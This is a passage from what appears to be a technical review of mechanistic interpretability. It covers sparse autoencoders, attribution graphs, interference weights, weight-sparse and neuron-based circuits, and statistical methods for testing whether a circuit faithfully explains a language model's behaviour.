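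| Active features | Activations of the two neurons | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

If only one feature is active, a ReLU sets the negative readings to zero and the result is exact. If two are active, each reads at half strength. The scheme works well when features are rarely active together, which is plausible for most topics a text might cover. But the first neuron now responds to all three features, so they can't be separated by looking at that neuron alone.

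But polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network uses superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways such neurons can arise. The simplest is a rotation. If two features lie along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), they are orthogonal, yet both neurons respond to both features.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features are directions that don't line up with neurons, researchers have to find the directions. The standard tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that they train on the activations of the first. It turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of feature activations $f$, then tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

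$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. A typical training objective is

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises bad reconstructions and the second penalises using many features at once. In the two-neuron example, an SAE that had learned the three directions would turn (0.5, 0.87) into A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0. Adding 1 to all three would give the same reconstruction, because the three directions sum to zero, but the second term rules it out. The features come without names, so researchers label them by looking at the texts that activate them and the output tokens they promote.

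An SAE describes the activations at one place in the model. A transcoder also uses a long list of sparse features, but it predicts an MLP block's output from its input. It can therefore replace the block's nonlinear calculation, which makes it easier to trace how one feature leads to another.

Both are approximations, and the errors can be serious. Bushnaq (*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, 2024) estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a single layer usually made a language model's predictions as bad as those of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. A circuit needs such dictionaries at many layers.

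The features may also be at the wrong level of detail. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature that makes Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, write "during". They collected twelve prompts that the model completes with that word, and no single feature was active on all twelve. Larger dictionaries tend to split features into more specific ones. A general feature can also stop responding to cases covered by a more specific feature, so that it represents something like "U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles".

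A more basic worry is that a feature can look interpretable even when the model has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that SAEs and several other methods can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. So even features with good labels need intervention tests, just as heads do.

### Sparse feature circuits

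Marks and colleagues introduced circuits built from SAE features in 2024. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reuse their code and benchmark. The procedure is close to the attribution searches in the previous section, with features in place of heads:

1. Attach SAEs to the outputs of attention layers and MLP blocks, and to the residual stream. Keep whatever each SAE fails to reconstruct as an extra error node.
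2. For each pair of prompts, estimate the effect of changing each feature with integrated gradients. Here, the blending is between the two activations of that one feature and not between the embeddings of the two prompts.
3. Keep the nodes with the highest scores.
4. Set every other node to its average value and measure the logit difference.

The benchmark tests subject-verb agreement with four kinds of sentence. For example, to continue "The athlete that the managers" with "like" and not "likes", the model has to use the plural "managers" and ignore the singular "athlete". A circuit made of attention heads could show which earlier words the answer depends on, but one made of features can also have separate nodes for, say, a plural noun and the start of a relative clause, at the positions where each matters.

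Without the error nodes, the circuit would describe a degraded version of the model. But the error nodes have no interpretation, so if the circuit needs them to reach a high score, part of the behaviour remains unexplained.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues took the replacement of model parts further. They trained cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $a^{\ell'}$ is the list of feature activations at layer $\ell'$, the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

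$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Cross-layer transcoders shorten the chains of features that a researcher has to follow. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path through seven successive Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into features at layer 1. But merging steps can hide some that matter. The ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, and if the model works that way, the shorter graph misrepresents it.

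Replacing all the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives what Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model. Their largest replacement model for an 18-layer test model has 10 million features. It predicted the same next token as the original model for 50% of the prompts in a set where the original was correct but with less than 80% confidence.

A replacement model that is wrong half the time would be a poor guide to any particular answer. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore make a local version that reproduces the original's activations and output exactly:

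1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. Freeze every head's attention weights at their recorded values.
3. Freeze the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream when it rescales it.
4. At each layer and token, add a constant error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction.

With these quantities frozen, everything between one feature and the next is addition and multiplication by constants. The input to feature $t$ is therefore a plain sum over the earlier nodes:

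$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of node $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of the routes from $s$ to $t$ that don't pass through another feature. Each term in the sum is one edge of the attribution graph. Suppose two earlier features have activations 3 and 2 and weights 0.5 and −0.2, and an error node contributes 0.3. The input is then 1.5 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.4. If the feature's threshold is 1, it becomes active with the value 1.4, and the three edges account for all of it. No averaging of gradients is necessary, because the relationship is exactly linear as long as everything frozen stays frozen.

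#### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can give millions of edges. To find the ones that matter, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and rescale them so that the edges into each node sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other, along routes of any length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

For example, suppose the output gets 0.7 of its input from feature X and 0.3 from feature Y, and X gets half of its own input from Y. Then Y's total influence on the output is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, more than twice the 0.3 from its direct edge. Pruning then removes the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

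The threshold makes a big difference to the size of the graph, as Ameisen and colleagues show for a prompt that asks for an acronym:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

(This score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes still in the graph and not from errors. It isn't the completeness that Wang and colleagues ask for, which concerns backups and other missing parts.)

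#### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku splits into parallel paths. In one path, a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 promotes answers ending in 5. Other paths estimate the sum's rough size, including one that combines "about 30" and "about 59" into a sum near 92. Together, the paths produce the answer 95.

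The step that matches a 6 with a 9 looks redundant, since a feature could apparently respond to "the sum ends in 5" straight away. The arithmetic doesn't allow it. Before its threshold, a feature's input is a sum of one contribution from each number, so

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

If a feature is active for both 1+4 and 2+3, its input is positive for each, so its input must also be positive for 1+3 or 2+4. The model therefore has to recognise particular pairs of digits before it can represent the sum correctly.

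Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the sign of groups of features in the original model, with the attention weights still frozen. Reversing the features for a last digit of 6 suppressed the whole last-digit path and left the rough-size path mostly intact. The model then answered 98. This is reasonably strong evidence for separate paths, because a single calculation would be unlikely to fail in only one digit. The wrong digit does not seem to come from adding the remaining last digit to itself. Adding 9 + 9 would explain the 8 in 98, but reversing the features for the 9 gave 91, and 6 + 6 would have given 92.

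#### Missing attention and other gaps

Freezing attention removes a large part of some explanations. Ameisen and colleagues ran the method on "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph traces the answer "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show why the model attended there, which is the whole mechanism in the induction circuit. The older analysis of attention heads explains this case better. In the Transformer Circuits Thread later in 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team described an extension that also breaks down the attention calculation.

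The graph's other gaps are harder to see. When a user asked for malware in scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes at those words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the source of the refusal. The graph also leaves out inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can determine the answer. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found "can't answer" features that a well-known person's name switches off. To find them, they had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

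Interventions agree with the graphs fairly well near the layer where the change is made. One layer later, the directions of the effects in the local replacement model and in the original model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 is perfect agreement), and the discrepancies grew with each further layer. A graph is a set of hypotheses about the original model, and these are more reliable for effects that span a few layers than for effects that span many.

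Each graph also covers only one prompt. The graph for 36+59 doesn't show which features the model uses for 48+27, so finding a circuit for addition requires comparing many graphs and deciding which features play the same role. Ameisen and colleagues grouped such features by hand.

### Interference weights

Researchers could go beyond single prompts by reading the connections between features directly from the weights, which are the same for every input. The weight between two features is again a virtual weight, the product of the direction in which one writes and the direction in which the other reads. But if there are more features than dimensions, many of these products will be non-zero by accident. In the two-neuron example, writing 1 along A adds −0.5 to anything that reads B, even if A and B are unrelated. Researchers call such a connection an interference weight if it does nothing useful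 or makes the predictions worse. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025) reproduced the effect in a small artificial network.

In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson showed interference weights in a trained one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). They expanded the model into virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs, which produced about 331 million weights, more than a hundred times the original number.

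In one example, the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN" in the word ACETYLCHOLINE. But the largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Looking for the largest weights would therefore pick out a connection that only makes the model's predictions worse.

Turner and colleagues therefore gave each weight two scores. Its helpfulness is how much the model's loss rises when they remove it. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much removing it changes the output probabilities in either direction:

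$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\right]$$

where $a$ lists what the weight adds to each logit on input $x$, and the variance uses the model's output probabilities $p$. Suppose a weight adds 0.2 to the logit of one token. If that token has a probability of 0.5, the variance is 0.2² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.01 and the effectiveness is 0.005. If its probability is 0.001, the effectiveness is only about 0.00002. This is why the large weight towards "utions" does little damage. Other paths have already made that token very unlikely.

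Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness moved "utions" far down the list and put "E" second. Across the model, nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, but moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful. Raw size was also informative for a feature that responds to Chinese text, whose largest weights pointed to the beginnings of Chinese characters and were among the most helpful.

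Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.33, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15% of the 331 million weights is still about 50 million, for a model with 2.9 million parameters. A better way of scoring weights would not help much, because 47.6% of a random sample of 7,765 weights were helpful on average. However, Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, and that 13.6% would preserve 99%.

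They conclude that the units are the problem, since the same model can be dense when described in one set of units and sparse in another. That is a reasonable guess, but the model's computation may not be sparse in any units that people would understand, and their experiment can't rule this out. The experiment does show that finding good features isn't enough to make the connections between them readable.

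### Splitting or thinning the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead of the activations. It writes the trained parameters $\theta$ as a sum of components,

$$\theta = \sum_c \theta_c$$

and looks for a sum in which any given input needs only a few of them. A small matrix shows what this can mean:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

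The second component outputs (0, 0) on the input (1, 1), so removing it doesn't change the output for that input. On the input (1, −1), the first component outputs (0, 0) and the second produces the entire output. Neither component corresponds to any single entry of the original matrix.

Turner and colleagues describe the earliest version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, as a search for components that add up to the original weights, with few active on each input and each as simple as possible. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition breaks the weights into rank-one pieces like the two above. It learns how much each piece matters on an input by randomly ablating pieces, which makes the method more stable and easier to scale. Later work extended it to small transformers, including GPT-2. The components belong to the model's own weights, so there are no errors from a separate network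 to explain. But Turner and colleagues point out that components in successive layers still pass information through the residual stream, and the virtual weights between them will have the same kind of interference.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers with most of their weights forced to zero, instead of searching for better units. Each neuron or head in these models has only a few connections. For each of a set of simple tasks, they used a learned mask to prune the model to the smallest circuit that could still do the task. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models with a similar pretraining loss. Ablating only the few nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

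The surviving weights are also easier to understand individually. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) scored non-zero weights one at a time across many contexts and found that a substantial fraction had a recognisable function.

At a given size, a model with sparser weights is a worse language model, though making the models larger improves the trade-off. A circuit found in such a model also explains only that model, not the dense models people use. Gao and colleagues tried to address this with "bridges", linear maps trained to convert between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing dense one, so that a mixture of layers from both still predicts text well. This would let someone change an activation in the sparse model and see the effect in the dense one, but the two models could still compute matching activations in different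 ways.

According to Turner and colleagues, Drori repeated the weight-sparse training and found circuits that were small and interpretable but unfaithful to what the sparse model computed. Making the weights sparse doesn't prevent a learned mask from exploiting the kind of coincidences described in the previous section.

### The return to neurons

All of this work assumes that ordinary neurons are inadequate, but several studies in 2026 disputed that. Arora and colleagues found that earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage by using the coordinates of an MLP block's output vector, after the block has mixed its neurons together. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' own activations before the mixing, which are more likely to have individual meanings because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

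On the subject-verb agreement benchmark in Llama 3.1 8B, this made the circuits about 100 times smaller, though still slightly larger than circuits of SAE features. Scoring the neurons with relevance patching instead of integrated gradients removed this difference, and about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness. Ablating those neurons also removed almost all of the behaviour. Matching SAE circuits in size is a good result for neurons, because they need no dictionary and leave no reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues also repeated one of Lindsey and colleagues' case studies, in which a model names the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate step from city to state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

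#### Goodfire's case

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire late in 2026, Cammarata makes a much broader claim, that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, which had shown a car feature apparently spreading into unrelated dog neurons. The new essay says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, so it was never a hidden car feature. It also attributes the messy last layers of InceptionV1 to the network's architecture. In a network with the same size and training data but later architectural improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

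Cammarata proposes that, in language models, most of a neuron's apparently unrelated meanings grow out of one another. One neuron began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy" and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that roughly 90% had one main job and about another 7% had two related jobs. Cammarata acknowledges how much these figures depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

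*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on each pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's strong activations by the earlier neurons that caused them and the later neurons they affected. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the others.

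They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron, and tested whether the descriptions predicted the neuron's activity. In one test, a second model used them to judge whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the comparison was with random text. In another, a model used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token. Substituting these predictions for the ablated neuron's activations undid 73% of the recoverable damage. This is better evidence than a plausible label, because a wrong description would fail these tests. However, distinguishing a relevant passage from random text is easy, and the token-by-token predictions cover only strong activations.

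#### Replies to Goodfire

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token if the loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In the ordinary dense models, the necessary share fell with size, but the number rose:

| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
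| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The model that Tigges and colleagues tested also has a shared expert that processes every token, and they left its neurons intact. Including these neurons raises the share of active neurons they kept from about 8% to about 18%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorted the tokens before the neurons received them.

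These numbers are a reason to doubt that researchers can interpret everything a large model does on a token, but they matter less for circuits. The 200 neurons in Arora and colleagues' circuits explain only the choice between a singular and a plural verb, and most of what the other neurons do is the same for both prompts in a pair.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked instead which texts the results came from. Neurons might be easy to describe on ordinary prose and hard to describe on gibberish, jailbreaks or patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. These are also the cases where an explanation would be most useful, since simply reading the prompt gives less idea of what the model will do.

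Earlier, however, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic had compared transcoder features with neurons whose weak activations they set to zero. The features were clearly better on every measure, including automated ratings of interpretability. The results may differ because the studies evaluated neurons differently. A neuron that responds to several topics gets a lower rating when the rating is based on the texts that activate it, even if the neuron has the same effect on the output for every topic.

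In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% of cases or fewer. However, making a model get a fact wrong usually meant changing many neurons, so even if each neuron is readable, explaining a single fact may require a long list of them. In *Part 2*, steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, but neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

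### Choosing a unit

| Unit | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | Few enough to patch one by one, and heads show where information moves | One unit can do many jobs, and an MLP block's computation stays hidden |
| SAE features | Nodes with recognisable meanings at any point in the model | Training a dictionary, unexplained errors, and features that split as it grows |
| Cross-layer transcoder features | Exact linear edges through the MLP calculation on a given prompt | Expensive training, frozen attention, and a new graph for every prompt |
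| Parameter components | Pieces of the model's own weights, which can cross the boundaries of heads and neurons | Mostly small models so far, and interference between layers remains |
| Weights of a weight-sparse model | Small circuits with few connections to read | A weaker model, and uncertain relevance to the dense models in use |
| Neurons | No extra training or reconstruction error | Large numbers per token, and little evidence yet on unusual inputs |

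For a behaviour that depends on moving information between words, as IOI does, attention heads are still the natural place to start. Inside MLP blocks, neurons are now the sensible first choice, mainly because they don't require training a dictionary and the evidence that dictionaries give smaller circuits has weakened. If the important neurons have no clear role in the behaviour, training a transcoder may be worthwhile.

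## Testing whether a candidate circuit accounts for the behaviour

A search returns a circuit even when it has not found the mechanism, so the circuit needs to be tested separately. Wang and colleagues gave formulas for their three criteria (faithfulness, completeness and minimality), which later researchers have refined and disputed.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality as formulas

Let $M$ be the whole model and $C$ the circuit. For IOI, $F(C)$ is the average logit difference when every node outside $C$ is ablated. Wang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if

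$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. Their 26-head circuit has a gap of 0.46 from the model's 3.56, so it keeps 87% of the model's logit difference.

A faithful circuit can still omit a backup. To test for completeness, they remove the same set of nodes $K$ from the circuit and from the model. The gap

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small for every set $K$ inside the circuit. In Wang and colleagues' imagined model with two identical circuits, suppose that either gives a logit difference of 4 alone and the candidate contains only one of them. If $K$ is the whole candidate, its score drops to 0 while the model still scores 4, so the gap is 4.

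A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only try a sample. Random sets gave small gaps, and so did whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers. The researchers then built sets one head at a time to make the gap as wide as possible. The gap reached 3.09, most of the model's logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete by their own criterion. The sets found this way usually mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious meaning.

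For minimality, every node $v$ in the circuit needs some set $K$ of other circuit nodes for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. The set $K$ is there because a head may matter only once its backups have gone. Every head in the IOI circuit passed with an effect of at least 1% of the model's logit difference. That is a low bar, since the researchers could choose a different $K$ for each head.

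They also scored a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup name movers. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so on faithfulness alone it scores better than the fuller circuit. Tests on random sets and whole classes of heads showed that it was less complete, but the worst-case search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

The formulas for minimality and completeness don't always match the ideas behind them. Niels and Iván, two researchers in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, give the example of a model in which node A does the task alone, while two other nodes always output +1 and −1. These outputs cancel, so removing both nodes is harmless, but removing only one makes the answer wrong. The circuit with all three nodes therefore counts as minimal, even though A alone is just as faithful and complete. If the researcher treats the two constant nodes as a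 single node, the same circuit is no longer minimal. The circuit made of A and the −1 node is incomplete by the formula, but removing the −1 node makes it complete.

### The normalised score

Most recent studies rescale a circuit's score in the same way as the effect of a patch:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is the chosen score, usually logit difference, and $\emptyset$ is the empty circuit, meaning the model with everything ablated. Suppose the model scores 4.0, the empty circuit 1.0 and the candidate 3.4. The candidate's faithfulness is (3.4 − 1.0)/(4.0 − 1.0) = 0.80. Dividing 3.4 by 4.0 would give 0.85, but the same calculation would give the empty circuit 0.25 instead of 0.

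The empty circuit's score depends on the corrupted prompts. If those prompts swap the two names, the fully ablated model favours the wrong name about as strongly as the original model favoured the right one, so $m(\emptyset)$ is about −4.0. A circuit that still scored 3.4 would then have a faithfulness of 7.4/8.0, or about 0.93. Faithfulness scores are therefore hard to compare between studies that use different corrupted prompts.

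The ratio can also go above 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 3.48 for one circuit of features in Pythia-70m, and only 0.07 and 0.23 for two circuits in a Gemma model. A score of 3.48 means the circuit favours one answer far more strongly than the full model does, which can happen when the circuit leaves out parts that work against that answer, as the negative name movers do in IOI. When the researchers lowered the threshold for including a feature, faithfulness moved slowly and unevenly towards 1.

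### Causal scrubbing

All these scores let the circuit keep its own activations, so they can't check anybody's account of what those activations mean. Causal scrubbing, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced in 2022, does check this. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* treats an interpretation as a claim about which activations one could swap without changing the behaviour. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, describe it as a way to evaluate claims about what information each part of a model holds and how the model combines it. In outline, the test works like this:

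1. State what information each part of the model carries and where it comes from.
2. Replace each part's activation with its activation on another input for which that information is the same.
3. Replace the activations of parts that supposedly don't matter with those from arbitrary inputs.
4. Check whether the behaviour survives.

The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit, which steer the name movers away from "John", carry some information about the name as well as the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with those from sentences in which the repeated name stood in the same place, whatever the name was, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. If the heads carried only the position, the swap would have made no difference. An ordinary faithfulness test would not have revealed the information about the name, because it leaves the heads'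 outputs as they are.

The hypothesis that every part depends on every detail of the input passes trivially, because it allows no swaps and so the behaviour cannot change. Passing therefore means little unless the hypothesis is specific.

The full test also takes a lot of computation, because it treats each path from input to output separately. In GPT-2 small, a path can bypass a layer's attention or go through one of its 12 heads, and can then bypass or enter the MLP block. That gives 26 options per layer and about $10^{17}$ paths in total. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* leaves out such tests because they are often intractable.

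### Hypothesis tests

Even without a claim about meaning, researchers can demand more than a high average score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideal properties of a circuit into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the model should each outscore the other on about half the prompts. They allowed a margin of 10 percentage points, so the circuit can win on anything from 40% to 60%.
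- **Independence.** They ablate the circuit and score what remains. If the circuit did all the work, the model's score on a prompt should give no information about the remainder's score on it.
- **Minimality.** They add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record the change. Repeating this shows how much a useless edge typically matters. An edge of the circuit fails if removing it has too small an effect by comparison.

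They applied the tests to six circuits that other researchers also use as benchmarks:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two transformers compiled from known programs | Both pass | Both pass | Both pass |
| Induction | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Docstring | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| IOI | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Greater-Than | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Failing a test is more informative than passing it, because a circuit passes whenever the data don't show a fault, and a small enough dataset will rarely show one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault.

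Shi and colleagues found large failures of minimality. They removed edges from each circuit, starting with the least important, and could delete about half of the Greater-Than circuit and a fifth of the IOI circuit with little effect on faithfulness. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head in the IOI circuit contributes something, because a head can be necessary even if many of its edges are not.

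Shi and colleagues also designed two easier tests that compare a circuit with random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits containing 30%. These circuits are clearly not arbitrary subgraphs, though they fall short of the ideal.

The other easier test compares the damage from ablating the circuit with the damage from ablating a random one. All four circuits passed when the random edges came from outside the circuit, but the docstring circuit failed when they could come from anywhere in the model. For IOI and Greater-Than, ablating the entire model with activations from corrupted prompts did less damage than ablating the circuit alone, possibly because a fully corrupted model still behaves like a normal model processing another prompt, while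 a partly corrupted one combines signals from two. Zero ablation didn't produce this pattern. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from ablation isn't enough to judge a circuit.

### Confidence bounds when many candidates are tried

A score measured on a few hundred prompts is an estimate, and common habits make the circuit look better than it is. Researchers check results as they come in and stop when the answer seems clear. They may also score many circuits and report the best. A 95% confidence interval misses the true value up to one time in 20, so about five of 100 candidates could have wrong intervals, and there is a good chance that the highest-scoring circuit is one whose score is an overestimate.

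Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposed intervals that remain valid under both habits. The score has to lie between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, the interval after $n$ prompts extends on either side of the average by

$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error, 0.05 for a 95% guarantee. Each sample size gets its own share of that chance, $\delta_n$, and the shares add up to $\delta$. The guarantee therefore covers every moment at which the researcher might look. After 2,000 prompts, $b_n$ is 0.070. The same kind of interval would be 0.030 if the researcher had fixed the sample size in advance and looked only once.

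To cover $K$ candidates, the researcher replaces $\delta$ with $\delta/K$ (the Bonferroni correction). With 100 candidates, this raises $b_n$ only from 0.070 to 0.077. In this example, allowing the researcher to keep checking the results raises $b_n$ much more than allowing for many candidate circuits does.

A tighter version of the interval uses imaginary bets. For each possible value of the true average, a gambler bets that the value is wrong. If the value is right, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. The interval excludes every value for which the bets would have grown the stake 20-fold. These intervals are much narrower when scores vary little from prompt to prompt.

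Asiaee tried both versions on sets of 3 to 13 heads for IOI, restoring the heads' clean activations in corrupted runs. With 2,000 prompts, the betting intervals extended only about 0.005 on either side of the estimate. The 13-head circuit recovered 0.972 of the clean score, and 357 prompts were enough to certify that the true figure was above 0.95.

But the three name movers alone recovered 0.964. Their restored activations come from a clean run, so they already carry the right name, regardless of how the model worked it out. The score can therefore hardly distinguish a whole circuit from its last step, even with a tighter interval. Asiaee notes more generally that the method certifies an estimate of a chosen quantity but doesn't show that the quantity captures the mechanism.

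### Ranking discovery methods with MIB

To compare discovery methods, researchers also have to deal with circuit size, since a larger circuit usually finds it easier to match the model. *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, scores each method over a range of sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. If $f(C_k)$ is the normalised faithfulness of the circuit with a proportion $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

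$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when circuits do the task well, while the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is 0 when they match the model at every size. Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.5 when they include up to half of the model's edges, and 1.5 when they include more. The method's CPR is 1, the same as for a perfect match, but its CMD is 0.5. CMD is the better measure for explaining what a model does, including its mistakes.

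The benchmark covers IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and ARC, a set of school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues also trained one model to contain a known IOI circuit, so that they could measure how well each method separates its edges from the rest (1 is perfect, and 0.5 is chance). A selection of the results:

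| Method | CMD, IOI, GPT-2 small | CMD, IOI, Qwen | CMD, colours, Qwen | CMD, harder ARC, Llama | Recovery of the known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
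| Learned edge mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | 0.74 |
| Attribution to whole nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended inputs does best on average, but its lead on CMD is small. Its CMD scores average 0.068 over the eleven combinations of model and task, compared with 0.075 for plain EAP.

Exact patching did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2 small, perhaps partly because it is so slow that Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it. It also measures each edge separately, so its scores don't show the effect of ablating thousands of edges together. The poor results for whole nodes are partly due to how edges are counted, because including one node counts as including all its outgoing edges.

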